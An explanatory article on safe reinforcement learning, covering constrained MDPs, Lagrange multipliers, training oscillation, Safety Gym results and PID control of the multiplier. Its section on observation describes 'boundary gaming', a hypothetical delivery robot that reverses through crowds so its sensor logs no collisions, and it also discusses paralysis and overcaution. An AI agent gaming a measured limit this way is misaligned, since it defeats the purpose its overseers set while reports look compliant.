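# Oscillation and paralysis in agents trained under competing safety constraints

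## How agents are trained to earn reward within safety limits

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions and receives a number, the reward, that scores the results. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that earn more reward. Researchers have used the method on games and robots, and developers now use it on language models. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost that counts unsafe events, and sets a limit on it. The agent should earn as much reward as it can while keeping its cost within the limit. An agent trained this way can swing between recklessness and overcaution during training, stop doing anything useful, or keep the measured cost low while still causing the harm that the cost was meant to count.

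For example, a delivery robot in an office building might earn a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers and incur a cost of 1 for each collision, however light. Each shift is an episode, a single run of the task from start to finish. The robot's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next action, or into probabilities over possible actions. Training could lead to three policies. The corridor policy cuts through a crowded corridor and averages 10 deliveries and 8 collisions per shift. The detour policy goes round the back and averages 6 deliveries and 2 collisions. The parked policy leaves the robot where it is, so it makes no deliveries and has no collisions. The building's managers will accept an average of up to 5 collisions per shift, so the cost limit, d, is 5.

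A designer could replace the separate limit with a fixed penalty, deducted from the reward for each collision, but the right penalty is hard to choose. At 0.5 per collision, the corridor policy nets 6 and the detour 5, so training favours the reckless route. At 1, the detour wins, 4 against 2. At 4, both routes score below zero, and the best policy is to stay parked. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, argues that a designer generally cannot work out the right penalty from the desired level of safety before training. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too severe a penalty may stop the agent from learning anything. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement accompanying the paper, explains the alternative through a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. The designer picks the acceptable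 collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

### The constrained problem and the price of cost

The standard mathematical form of this idea is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to work by Eitan Altman in 1999. A CMDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward function, and one or more cost functions with a limit for each. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, whatever happened earlier. Write J(π) for the expected total reward per episode under policy π, and J_C(π) for the expected total cost. The problem is then to

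maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Many papers also discount, giving later rewards and costs less weight, but the robot example leaves this out. The detour policy satisfies the limit and the corridor policy does not, but the robot can do better than the detour. If it tosses a fair coin at the start of each shift to choose between the two routes, it averages 8 deliveries and exactly 5 collisions. In Altman's theory, the best policy in a CMDP may have to be a random mixture like this one.

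To find a good policy by trial and error, researchers usually fold the limit into the objective. The result is the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where λ, the multiplier, is never negative. It works as a price, since each unit of expected cost takes λ off the score. The λd term adds the same amount under every policy, so for a fixed λ the task is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of r − λc at each step, where r and c are that step's reward and cost. Standard algorithms can handle that with small changes, which probably explains much of the method's popularity. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation".

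Unlike the fixed fine, this price moves. The basic update is

λ ← max(0, λ + K(J_C − d)),

where K is a step size and J_C is the average cost under the latest policy. Suppose λ is 0.5, K is 0.1, and the robot is following the corridor policy with 8 collisions per shift. The overshoot is 3, so the new price is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8. At that price the corridor nets 3.6 and the detour 4.4, so the advantage has passed to the detour. The max(0, …) matters at the other end. With λ at 0.2 and a cost of 2, the sum would come to −0.1, and a negative price would pay the robot for colliding. The rule stops at zero instead.

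Primal-dual training updates the policy and the multiplier together, each in response to the other. Real policies move gradually instead of jumping between routes, and the trainer can only estimate J_C from a finite batch of episodes. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out that under certain assumptions this training provably converges to an optimal policy within the safety limit, but the policies produced during training often break that limit.

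### Limits on an average, an episode or a step

A limit on J_C restricts only the average cost, so individual episodes can go far over it. The coin-tossing robot satisfies a limit of 5 although half its shifts have about 8 collisions each. A robot with 99 collision-free shifts and one shift of 500 collisions would also satisfy it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways of writing a safety constraint, some of them much stricter. A limit on every episode requires, with probability 1, that the episode's total cost stay at or below the threshold, and the coin-tossing robot does not meet this requirement. A limit on every step requires the same of each action's cost. With a cost of 1 per collision and a threshold below 1, it forbids all collisions.

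A designer can also limit the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in the episode. This probability is hard to limit directly, but it can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, which the designer can limit instead. Keeping that expected number at or below 0.05 per shift keeps the chance of any unsafe step at or below 5%. The substitute limit may rule out policies that the original would have allowed.

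Multiplier methods suit the average form because expected costs add up over steps just as rewards do, so the two can be combined into one number. A limit on every step is harder to combine with the reward. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of torque limits on a robot arm, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware. They note that designers often enforce such limits with an external mechanism, such as a safety filter.

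A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes before it reaches the motors. If the action would break a constraint, the filter blocks it or substitutes a nearby safe one. The multiplier only affects which policy the robot learns and isn't used after training, so a robot trained with a large penalty for collisions can still drive into someone. A filter works from the first step without any learning, but it needs rules or a model to predict which actions are unsafe, and errors in the model let unsafe actions through.

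Many designs use both. Bista warns that if engineers add the filter only after training, the policy may never have learned to avoid unsafe actions by itself. If the filter runs during training, the learning algorithm has to credit each outcome to the action the robot executed rather than the one the policy proposed, which may not have caused that outcome.

### The Safety Gym benchmark

Much of the evidence about training under limits comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in November 2019. It has three robots: Point, which moves in a plane with one control for turning and one for driving; Car, which has two independently powered wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs and twelve joints to control, so it must first learn to walk. Each robot faces three tasks: reach a goal, press the right button, or push a box to a goal. A new target appears after each success.

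The clutter comes in five kinds. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot should not enter, though they don't physically block it. Vases are fragile objects that it should not touch. The other three are fixed pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called "gremlins". The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so the robot cannot memorise a route. Level 0 has no unsafe elements, level 1 has some and level 2 has many, which makes 18 environments with constraints and 9 without.

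The benchmark assigns a cost of 1 to each step on which the robot does anything unsafe and 0 to every other step, so the total cost is the number of unsafe steps. A step has the same cost whether the robot brushes a vase, rams it, or touches two at once. Episodes last 1,000 steps. Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 per episode, so a robot may on average be unsafe for up to 2.5% of its steps. They recorded the average reward per episode, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is a training run's total cost divided by its number of steps.

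Their baseline results show how much reward agents can lose when trained to be safe. They ran PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with and without a multiplier. Across the 18 environments, PPO with the multiplier averaged 2.6% of the plain version's excess cost but only 24% of its reward. They had tuned the algorithms by hand and warned that better settings might exist, so these figures may not be the best achievable.

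### What an observer would measure

An agent's behaviour can change between training updates and between steps within an episode. In the Point and Car experiments, each round of training used 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, and a full run of 10 million steps had about 333 rounds. The policy and the multiplier stayed fixed within each episode. A plot of average cost per update therefore averages out the changes within episodes, and a video of one episode cannot show how the next policy will differ.

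Training oscillation is the repeated swinging of cost, reward and multiplier from one training update to the next. It is visible when all three are plotted against the update number. The delivery robot's plot could show 8, 2, 8, 2 collisions per shift while the multiplier alternates between 0.5 and 0.8, because of the update rule itself. Stooke and colleagues published a real plot of this kind from Doggo's button task with a cost limit of 200. Cost and multiplier rose and fell throughout training, a quarter of a cycle out of step. They saw such swings, or an overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried.

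Averages can hide the swings, because ten updates that alternate between 8 and 2 collisions have the same average as ten updates at a steady 5. Ray and colleagues concede that their cost rate has this weakness. Stooke and colleagues instead add up only the excess over the limit at each update, so with a limit of 5, the alternating run scores 15 and the steady run scores 0. The swings also matter after training, because the policy that the engineers end up with depends on the update at which they stop.

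Researchers are still working on this instability. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "a broadly recognized challenge" even for methods with a single multiplier, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a new controller to reduce it.

Chattering is rapid switching back and forth across a boundary within an episode, as when a delivery robot near a person brakes and restarts several times a second. It can happen long after training has finished. It should be measured in switches per second. The intervention rate, a common metric for safety filters, records only how often the filter changes the policy's action, so it can't distinguish chattering from one long intervention. A filter that overrides every other action scores 50%, and so does one that takes over for the first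 half of the episode and then leaves the policy alone. Cost may not reveal chattering either, since the robot can chatter without hitting anyone.

Paralysis is failure to act or make progress although a safe and useful action exists. Its symptoms are low reward and low cost, but an observer also has to show that a better action was available. A delivery robot that waits because people are blocking every route is not paralysed. In Ray and colleagues' tests, PPO with a multiplier kept the Doggo robot's cost close to the limit, but its reward was 0.0 as a share of what plain PPO earned. We can't tell from that figure alone whether Doggo could have walked both safely and usefully. Stooke and colleagues later got fairly high rewards from Doggo on a cluttered goal task by controlling the multiplier better, which suggests that it could, though their cost limit of 50 was twice as high as Ray and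 colleagues'.

An agent can be paralyzed while it keeps moving. In Asimov's *Runaround* (1942), a robot on Mercury is ordered to fetch selenium, but the order is casually worded and the robot's rule of self-preservation is unusually strong. The robot circles the selenium pool at the distance where the two exactly balance. When the engineers increase the danger, it circles at a different distance and still brings nothing back.

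Boundary gaming means satisfying a limit as measured while defeating its purpose. Because the measurements stay within the limit, an observer needs a second, independent measure of harm to detect it. Suppose the delivery robot registers collisions only through its front bumper and learns to reverse through crowds. Its logged collision count stays under 5 while staff complaints rise. A robot that uses all 5 allowed collisions to make more deliveries is not gaming the limit, because the managers chose to allow that many.

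Critics of constrained training raise a broader form of this worry, arguing that a badly designed cost function can produce an unsafe agent just as a badly designed reward can, so constraints only move the difficulty of specifying what people want from the reward to the cost function. Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn cost functions from human judgements, as they already do with rewards, and that a rule against hitting people should transfer between tasks more easily than the reward for a particular task. The second claim is a conjecture, and neither addresses the problem of a robot whose sensors miss a collision.

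## Why the safety penalty and the policy oscillate during training

In primal-dual training, the multiplier rises while the agent is above its safety limit and falls while the agent is below it. The multiplier tends to overshoot the value that would keep the agent at the limit. Suppose the delivery robot averages 8 collisions per shift against its limit of 5, and its policy moves gradually between the two routes. The multiplier begins to climb, but at first the penalty is too small to outweigh the extra deliveries, so the collisions continue. Many updates later, the penalty is large enough for the policy to start shifting to the quieter route. The average is still above 5, so the multiplier keeps climbing until the average falls to 5. By then the multiplier is higher than it needs to be, so the policy keeps shifting, to 4 collisions and then 3, and the robot gives up deliveries that the managers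 would have accepted. The multiplier now falls slowly, and the robot stays overcautious until the corridor's extra deliveries outweigh the penalty again. Collisions then climb back above 5 while the multiplier is too low to stop them, and the cycle repeats.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the instability to this delay, and reports that the instability gets worse when a neural network sets a separate penalty weight for each state. A late correction in one state then also changes the penalty for similar states that did not need it.

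The penalty cannot simply settle for a second reason. At 2/3 per collision, the robot's corridor route nets 10 − 5.33 = 4.67 and the detour nets 6 − 1.33 = 4.67, so every random mixture of the two also nets 4.67. The best policy within the limit is the even mixture, but at this penalty it scores no higher than any other. A slightly higher penalty makes the detour best on every shift, and a slightly lower one makes the corridor best. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, warn against treating a constrained problem as an ordinary one with a fixed penalty, even the optimal penalty. The penalty and the policy have to reach their right values together.

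### A toy model of the loop

The cycle appears even in a model with two moving parts. Write x for how boldly an agent acts. Its reward is x, its cost is also x, and the limit is 1, so the best it can do is x = 1. The Lagrangian is x − λ(x − 1). Training moves x in the direction that raises this score, and moves λ according to the excess cost:

x' = 1 − λ

λ' = α(x − 1)

A prime means the rate of change per update, and α sets the speed of the multiplier relative to the policy. Both quantities are at rest only when x = 1 and λ = 1. Differentiating the first equation gives x'' = −λ', and substituting the second gives

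x'' = −α(x − 1).

A weight on a frictionless spring obeys the same equation. The pull towards 1 grows with the distance from 1, and there is no friction to damp the motion, so x oscillates around 1 indefinitely. The period is 2π/√α, or about 63 updates for α = 0.01. A cycle that starts from a cost of 1.5 and a multiplier of 1 runs as follows.

| Update | Cost x | Multiplier λ | State of the loop |
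|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.00 | Cost is over the limit and the multiplier is rising |
| 16 | 1.0 | 1.05 | Cost meets the limit but is falling at its fastest |
| 31 | 0.5 | 1.00 | The policy is overcautious and the multiplier is falling |
| 47 | 1.0 | 0.95 | Cost meets the limit but is rising at its fastest |
| 63 | 1.5 | 1.00 | The cycle starts again |

The robot's reward and cost are straight lines, like the toy model's. If the robot takes the corridor with probability p, it averages 6 + 4p deliveries and 2 + 6p collisions. More generally, as Ding and colleagues note, one can rewrite a CMDP in terms of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, which makes both reward and cost linear. Most training algorithms adjust the policy instead of these frequencies, so their dynamics are more complicated than the toy model's.

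Real training also moves in discrete steps, and the order of the updates affects the swings. If each step adds 1 − λ to x and α(x − 1) to λ, computing both from the old values, the swings grow by a factor of √(1 + α) per step. For α = 0.01, this is about 0.5% per step and 37% per cycle, so a swing of 0.5 either side of the limit becomes 0.68 after one cycle and 0.94 after two. If the multiplier's update uses the new x instead, the swings stay bounded but don't shrink.

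These are instances of general results about two-player games in which one player tries to raise a score and the other to lower it, as the policy and the multiplier do with the Lagrangian. *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues, 2018) proved that alternating updates are more stable than simultaneous ones. For games like the toy model, where the score depends on the product of the two players' variables, *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) states that simultaneous updates diverge at any constant step size, while alternating updates stay bounded if the step is small enough.

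Simultaneous updating is equivalent to alternating updating with a cost reading that is one update old, and this delay is enough to turn steady swings into growing ones. With a reading four updates old, the toy model's swings more than triple each cycle.

Delays like that occur in practice. Stooke and colleagues alternated their updates, but each training batch took 128 steps from each of 104 copies of the environment, and a Safety Gym episode lasts 1,000 steps. An episode therefore spanned about eight batches, and its total cost came from about eight successive policies. They don't measure how much this contributed to the swings they saw.

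### Where friction comes from

The general version of the spring equation dates from 1988, when Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, studied neural networks that had to minimise a quantity f(x) while satisfying g(x) = 0. Here x is a long list of numbers, such as a network's weights. In safe reinforcement learning, f is the negative of the reward, −J, and g is the excess cost, J_C − d. (An inequality such as J_C ≤ d needs an extra variable or a floor under λ, but the analysis is much the same.) With a multiplier speed of α, the two update rules combine into

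x'' + A x' + α g(x)∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

Here ∇g is the direction in which g rises fastest, and ∇² is a matrix of second derivatives, which measure curvature. The last term of the first equation acts as a spring, pulling the weights back towards the constraint. The middle term is friction, and A is the damping matrix. Platt and Barr define the system's energy as ½|x'|² for motion plus ½αg² for the stretched spring, and show that it changes at a rate of −x'ᵀAx'. If A is positive definite, friction opposes movement in every direction, so the energy falls and, as long as x stays bounded, the system comes to rest with the constraint satisfied. Movement in a direction where A is negative increases the energy instead.

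In the toy model, reward and cost are both linear, so A is zero. Adding curvature to the reward, so that extra boldness brings diminishing returns, damps the oscillation. With a reward of x − 0.01(x − 1)², each cycle's swing is a little over half the size of the one before. With x − 0.1(x − 1)², the cost returns to 1 without oscillating.

Platt and Barr encountered both cases. In a travelling-salesman problem, where the task is to find a short tour of many cities, their objective was quadratic and the constraints were piecewise linear. The friction was positive everywhere and the system settled. In a decoding problem, where the network had to recover a pattern of ones and zeros from a noisy signal, the objective was linear and the system oscillated without damping. They stopped the oscillations by adding a penalty proportional to the square of the constraint violation, which supplies friction.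 Penalty strengths from 0.02 to 2 worked.

For an agent with a deep network, the damping matrix is −∇²J + λ∇²J_C. This matrix is not guaranteed to be positive definite, because the expected reward of a neural network policy curves upward in some regions of weight space, curves downward in others, and is flat elsewhere. Damping may be strong in some directions and absent or negative in others, and it changes during training. That may be why the same algorithm settles on some tasks and keeps oscillating on others.

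### The multiplier as an integral controller

Stooke and colleagues describe the same loop in terms of control engineering. The cost limit is the target, the excess cost is the error, and the multiplier is the control that the trainer adjusts to remove the error. Ignoring the floor at zero, the multiplier after k updates is its starting value plus K times the sum of every excess so far. Engineers call this integral control because the setting depends on the accumulated error.

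An advantage of integral control is that it can settle only when the error is zero. If the penalty depended only on the current excess, it would vanish whenever cost exactly met the limit, and the policy would drift back over. Because reward constantly pushes the policy toward violation, holding it at the limit requires a constant penalty, which the accumulated sum of past errors can supply.

The drawback is that the sum also reflects errors that have since gone away. After a long stretch over the limit, the multiplier is still high when cost gets back to the limit, an effect called windup. The multiplier rises as long as cost is above the limit, so it peaks when cost falls back to the limit. In a regular oscillation, that is a quarter of a cycle after cost peaks, which explains the gap between the two curves in Stooke and colleagues' plot of the Doggo robot. They regard this lag as typical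 of a badly tuned integral controller. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a different safe-training algorithm, likewise attributes the oscillation and overshoot to updates that use only the integral. Stooke and colleagues' remedy is PID control, which adds terms for the present error and its trend.

### How the multiplier's speed changes the swings

Stooke and colleagues saw oscillations across Safety Gym when they trained PPO with the ordinary multiplier update. On Doggo's button task, with a multiplier learning rate of 0.01, cost and reward both oscillated at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. This learning rate is K in the multiplier's update and corresponds to α in the toy model.

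They then varied this rate over several orders of magnitude on a cluttered goal task for Doggo, with a limit of 50. As the rate rose, the swings in cost became smaller and quicker, and eventually disappeared. The toy model reproduces the smaller, quicker swings but not their disappearance. In the model, the size of the swing in cost is the multiplier's initial error divided by √α, so making the multiplier four times as fast halves both the size and the period of the swing. In these experiments the multiplier started at zero, so its initial error was the full value that the task required.

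The toy model doesn't predict that the swings will disappear. In Platt and Barr's system, strengthening the constraint first caused damped oscillations, then made them faster and longer-lasting. One likely reason the swings disappear despite these results is that a very fast multiplier keeps hitting its floor of zero, which neither model includes.

However, the runs with the fastest multipliers earned less reward on the goal task. To find out why, Stooke and colleagues compared rates of 0.001 and 0.1 on Doggo's button task, with a limit of 200. Their algorithm divides the objective by 1 + λ to keep the policy's steps a steady size, so the weight on cost is λ/(1 + λ), which lies between 0 and 1. At the faster rate, this weight swung between its extremes over the first 500 updates, so the policy alternated between training almost entirely to cut cost and almost entirely to earn reward. Average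 cost stayed under control, but the robot earned less reward, apparently because it could not learn steadily.

So an engineer who can adjust only this rate has to compromise between large, slow swings in unsafe behavior and violent swings in the penalty weight. The right compromise also depends on the task's units. When Stooke and colleagues multiplied all rewards by ten, training behaved as though they had divided the controller's settings by ten, because the penalty weight needed to balance the reward was ten times as high. A rate that works on one task can be far too slow on another.

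### What the convergence proofs guarantee

Several groups have proved that primal-dual training converges, but most of the proofs do not cover the policy an engineer has at the end of a run, so they may not contradict these results.

Some proofs concern the limit of infinitely long training. According to Stooke and colleagues, these have relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has nearly adapted to each of its values before the next change. They point out that many policies may violate the safety constraint before the penalty takes full effect. In their tests on the goal task, slower multipliers also produced larger and longer oscillations. Ding and colleagues add that a guarantee about infinitely long training allows any amount of oscillation in a finite run.

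Other proofs give a definite rate, but for an average over all the policies that training has produced. The reason an average behaves well is visible in the update rule. Each update raises the multiplier by at least K times the excess cost, so after T updates

average excess cost ≤ (λ_T − λ_0)/(KT).

If the multiplier stays within a fixed range, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows, however much the cost swings. In the toy model with α = 0.01, the multiplier never rises more than about 0.05 above its starting value, so the average excess after 1,000 updates is at most about 0.005, even though the cost still reaches 1.5 in every cycle.

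An engineer could use the average by storing every policy from training and drawing one at random for each run. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this takes a lot of memory, and that the limit holds only on average over the draw, so any single policy may break it badly. Averaging the weights of the stored networks would not help, because the resulting network may not behave like the average of the networks. In practice, engineers deploy the last policy or one from a late checkpoint. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control (2019)* similarly notes that the multiplier's current value may produce an unsafe policy during training, so the multiplier method may not suit problems where safety during training is crucial.

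### Getting the last policy to settle

A last-iterate guarantee is a proof that the final policy itself gets close to the best policy within the limit. Ding and colleagues gave two such proofs in 2023, for methods that update the policy and multiplier simultaneously and at the same speed. Each method adds some of the friction that the toy model lacks.

The first method is regularisation, which adds terms to the objective that favour moderate solutions. One term rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions. Each value of the multiplier then has a single best policy, so the delivery robot would no longer be indifferent between its routes when the multiplier is 2/3. The other term reduces the multiplier by a small fraction of its value at each update.

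The leak damps the oscillation but shifts the resting point. In the toy model, a leak of 0.1% per update shrinks the swings by only about 3% per cycle, and cost settles at 1.1 instead of 1. A leak of 1% shrinks them by about 27% per cycle, but cost settles at 2. Getting close to the true optimum therefore requires very weak regularisation, which makes convergence slow. Ding and colleagues' bound on the number of updates grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the error allowed in reward and in the constraint, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 64. They also show that aiming for a slightly stricter limit can make the last policy satisfy the original limit exactly.

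Their second method is optimistic, a technical term for algorithms that first predict where the policy and multiplier are heading and then update each in response to the prediction. Suppose the toy policy responds to the multiplier's expected value one update ahead, λ + λ', instead of its present value. The first equation becomes x' = 1 − λ − α(x − 1), and differentiating it gives

x'' + αx' + α(x − 1) = 0.

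The new middle term acts as friction. At α = 0.01, it shrinks the swings by about 27% per cycle, which almost exactly cancels the 37% growth caused by one update of delay. Cost still settles at exactly 1 because the prediction equals the current value once the system is at rest.

For this method, Ding and colleagues proved that the distance to the optimum shrinks by a constant factor with each update. The factor depends on the problem and could be very close to 1. The proof assumes that every state has some chance of being the starting state and that all optimal policies visit the states equally often. In a numerical test with the same step size for every method, an ordinary primal-dual method oscillated and finished with a policy that broke the constraint. The optimistic method hardly oscillated and earned the most reward, while the regularised one settled at a slightly lower reward. A PID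 method also hardly oscillated, but its reward was well below the best.

Lu and colleagues improved on the regularised result in 2026. They show that the ordinary method oscillates even in a simple problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses between two options. One option gives a reward of 1, but the agent must pick the other at least 70% of the time. The best policy picks the rewarded option 30% of the time, and the ordinary method kept swinging above and below that share.

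Their own method regularises both the policy and the multiplier, and updates the multiplier slowly enough for the policy to stay close to the best response to its current value. After the last update, it fixes the multiplier and trains a final policy. Given a good initial policy, the bound on the work grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5, where ε is the error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 11. The proof allows several constraints at once and doesn't require every state to be a possible starting state. In two small grid worlds, with 21 and 25 states, the method converged without oscillating and faster than the five earlier methods they compared it with.

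These proofs still don't cover agents like those in Safety Gym. They assume that some policy stays strictly inside the limit, which is usually harmless because the parked robot does so. However, the main results are for policies that store a separate probability for every action in every state, which is impossible for a robot with continuous sensor readings. The extensions to larger problems use log-linear policies, which score each action by a weighted sum of fixed features, and require those features to represent the value of actions very accurately. Up to constants, Ding and colleagues require an error below ε⁸ and Lu and colleagues one below ε⁴. For ε = 0.1, these limits are one part in a hundred million and one part in ten thousand.

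A deep network learns its own features as it trains, and no one knows how to guarantee that kind of accuracy for it. Some other proofs allow broader classes of policy but add a condition on how the policy responds to changes in its parameters. Lu and colleagues note that even log-linear policies fail this condition. They leave to future work both general function approximation, which would include deep networks, and tests on large control tasks.

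## How feedback controllers damp the oscillation

The methods with last-iterate proofs damp the training loop, but the proofs don't extend to deep networks. In 2020, Stooke and colleagues took a more practical approach, keeping the usual policy training and changing only the rule that sets the multiplier. The ordinary rule responds only to the accumulated excess cost. Their PID rule also responds to the current excess and to how fast cost is rising.

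### The PID multiplier, line by line

After each batch of experience, the trainer estimates the average cost per episode, J_C, and compares it with the previous estimate, J_prev. The update has five lines:

1. Δ = J_C − d
2. ∂ = max(0, J_C − J_prev)
3. I ← max(0, I + Δ)
4. λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)
5. J_prev ← J_C

Here Δ is the excess cost (negative when the policy is inside its limit), ∂ is the latest rise in cost, and I is the running sum of the excesses. The gains K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of the proportional, integral and derivative responses. With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the ordinary multiplier update.

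Suppose the delivery robot's running sum is 5, and its last two averages were 7 and 8 collisions per shift against a limit of 5. Let K_P be 0.05, and let K_I and K_D both be 0.1. The excess is 3, the rise is 1 and the sum goes up to 8, so the multiplier is 0.15 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.05. If the next average is 6, the excess is 1, the rise counts as zero and the sum is 9, so the multiplier is 0.05 + 0.9 = 0.95. The penalty eases while the robot is still over its limit, whereas the ordinary rule would have raised the multiplier from 0.8 to 0.9 on the same readings.

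The rule also keeps I, ∂ and λ from falling below zero. Without the floor under I, a long safe stretch would build up a large negative sum. After 100 updates at 2 collisions per shift, the sum would be −300, and if collisions then rose to 8, it would take another 100 updates to return to zero. The floor under ∂ makes the rule resist increases in cost but not decreases. The floor under λ is still needed because the proportional term is negative when cost is below the limit.

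The five lines put no upper limit on the sum, so windup can still happen. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the integral term usually grows fast when the limit is tight and the initial policy is unsafe, and replaces the sum with a weighted average of past excesses. This stops the build-up, but old errors fade from the average. If cost stayed at the limit, the average would shrink to zero, and so would the penalty. A policy that needs a constant penalty would then settle above the limit. Several later implementations use a cruder remedy, capping the multiplier at 100.

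The policy then trains on the rescaled objective (J − λJ_C)/(1 + λ). Without the division, a multiplier of 99 would make the cost part of each policy step 99 times its normal size, which could undo much of what the network had learned. The code in *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation of SafePO, a library of safe-training algorithms, also applies the division to the ordinary multiplier, without PID. Stooke and colleagues also trained separate estimators for future reward and future cost, because a single estimator of r − λc would go out of date whenever λ jumped.

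### Adding friction to the toy model

In the toy model, where x is both reward and cost and the limit is 1, the ordinary multiplier left the policy oscillating like a weight on a frictionless spring. A proportional term adds β(x − 1) to the multiplier, where β plays the part of K_P. The multiplier's rate of change becomes λ' = α(x − 1) + βx', and since x'' = −λ', the motion follows

x'' + βx' + α(x − 1) = 0.

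The middle term acts as friction, and the designer chooses its strength. At β = 2√α, which is 0.2 for α = 0.01, the system is critically damped, meaning that it returns to the limit as fast as it can without oscillating. Every run in the next table starts from a cost of 1.5 and a total multiplier of 1, as in the earlier undamped example.

| Update | Cost, β = 0 | Cost, β = 0.05 | Cost, β = 0.2 | Cost, β = 1 |
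|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.26 | 1.43 |
| 31 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 1.09 | 1.37 |
| 47 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.31 |
| 63 | 1.50 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.27 |

With too little friction the swings persist for a while, and with too much the policy returns slowly and spends a long time over the limit. The proportional term vanishes when cost reaches the limit, so the resting point stays at exactly 1 whatever the term's strength, whereas the leak in Ding and colleagues' regularised method moved it. Their optimistic method is a special case of the same equation, with β equal to α. At α = 0.01, β is then a twentieth of its critical value.

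The result carries over to a network with many weights. Stooke and colleagues show that the proportional term adds β∇g∇gᵀ to Platt and Barr's damping matrix, where g is the excess cost and ∇g the direction in which it rises fastest. The extra term removes energy at a rate of β times the square of the speed at which cost changes. It therefore never adds energy, but it also doesn't damp movement that leaves cost unchanged.

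Platt and Barr's own remedy, a penalty on the squared violation, adds the same term and a second that depends on the curvature of the cost and may counteract the first. It also changes the policy's training objective, whereas the PID rule changes only the multiplier. With either method, an engineer can't calculate the critical value for a deep network in advance, because it depends on how strongly the policy responds to the penalty, which changes during training.

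### What the derivative term anticipates

The proportional and integral terms add nothing to the penalty until cost has crossed the limit. The derivative term can act earlier. If a robot's collisions climb from 1 to 2 to 3 per shift, it is still within a limit of 5, but the trend suggests that it will soon exceed it. Penalizing the increase slows it and gives the other terms more time.

In the toy model, cost climbs by 1 per update while the multiplier is zero. A derivative gain of 0.5 reduces this to two thirds, which makes the first overshoot about 18% smaller. Once the swings have begun, though, the derivative term slows each rise without reducing the height of the swings, so the damping has to come from the proportional term. With a derivative gain above 1, the correction is larger than the change it responds to, and the toy policy jerks forwards and backwards on alternate updates. Stooke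 and colleagues warn that derivative control may be prone to instability in general.

Noise is a bigger practical problem. In their set-up, about 13 episodes end in each batch. If the cost of single episodes varied by about 36 either side of the average, the batch average would vary by about 10 and the difference between successive averages by about 14, so a real rise of 1 per update would be undetectable. Noise also biases the term upwards, because the floor replaces random falls with zero, so they can't cancel the random rises. Even with no trend, the average measured rise in this example would be between 5 and 6 per update.

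Stooke and colleagues dealt with this by comparing cost readings 15 updates apart, so that a steady trend has time to grow while the noise stays the same size. They also smoothed the proportional and derivative terms with moving averages, and each new reading counted for only 5% of the proportional term's average. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) builds similar smoothing into the definition of its controller, with an adjustable setting that gives ordinary proportional-integral control at zero. Because smoothing averages in old readings, it brings back some of the delay the controller is meant to overcome.

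### Results in Safety Gym

Most of Stooke and colleagues' experiments used PI control, which has proportional and integral terms but no derivative term. On Doggo's button task, adding a proportional gain of 1 damped the ordinary multiplier's swings at all four cost limits, from 50 to 200, and the robot still earned good rewards.

For Doggo's cluttered goal task, with a limit of 50, they repeated the sweep of K_I with K_P at 0.25 and at 1. In both cases, most of the oscillation fell to the level of the noise once K_I was above 0.0001, and reward stayed fairly high as long as K_I was below 0.1. Workable values of K_I therefore span a factor of about 1,000.

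They also compared each run's summed excess cost with its final reward. PI control reached combinations of high reward and low total violation that the ordinary multiplier did not reach at any speed they tried. The total violation also fell on the three other tasks in the sweep: a simple goal task for Point and button tasks for Car and Doggo. In each case the improvement held for K_I below 0.1. Above that, the fast integral dominated and the proportional term made little difference.

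PI control also avoided the sharp swings in the penalty weight that had reduced the reward under fast integral control. On Doggo's button task, with a K_I of 0.001, it kept the penalty weight fairly steady despite the noise, so the policy could learn from reward at every update. It damped most of the swings in cost and kept the reward high. A controller's quality therefore depends on how steady it keeps both the penalty weight and the cost.

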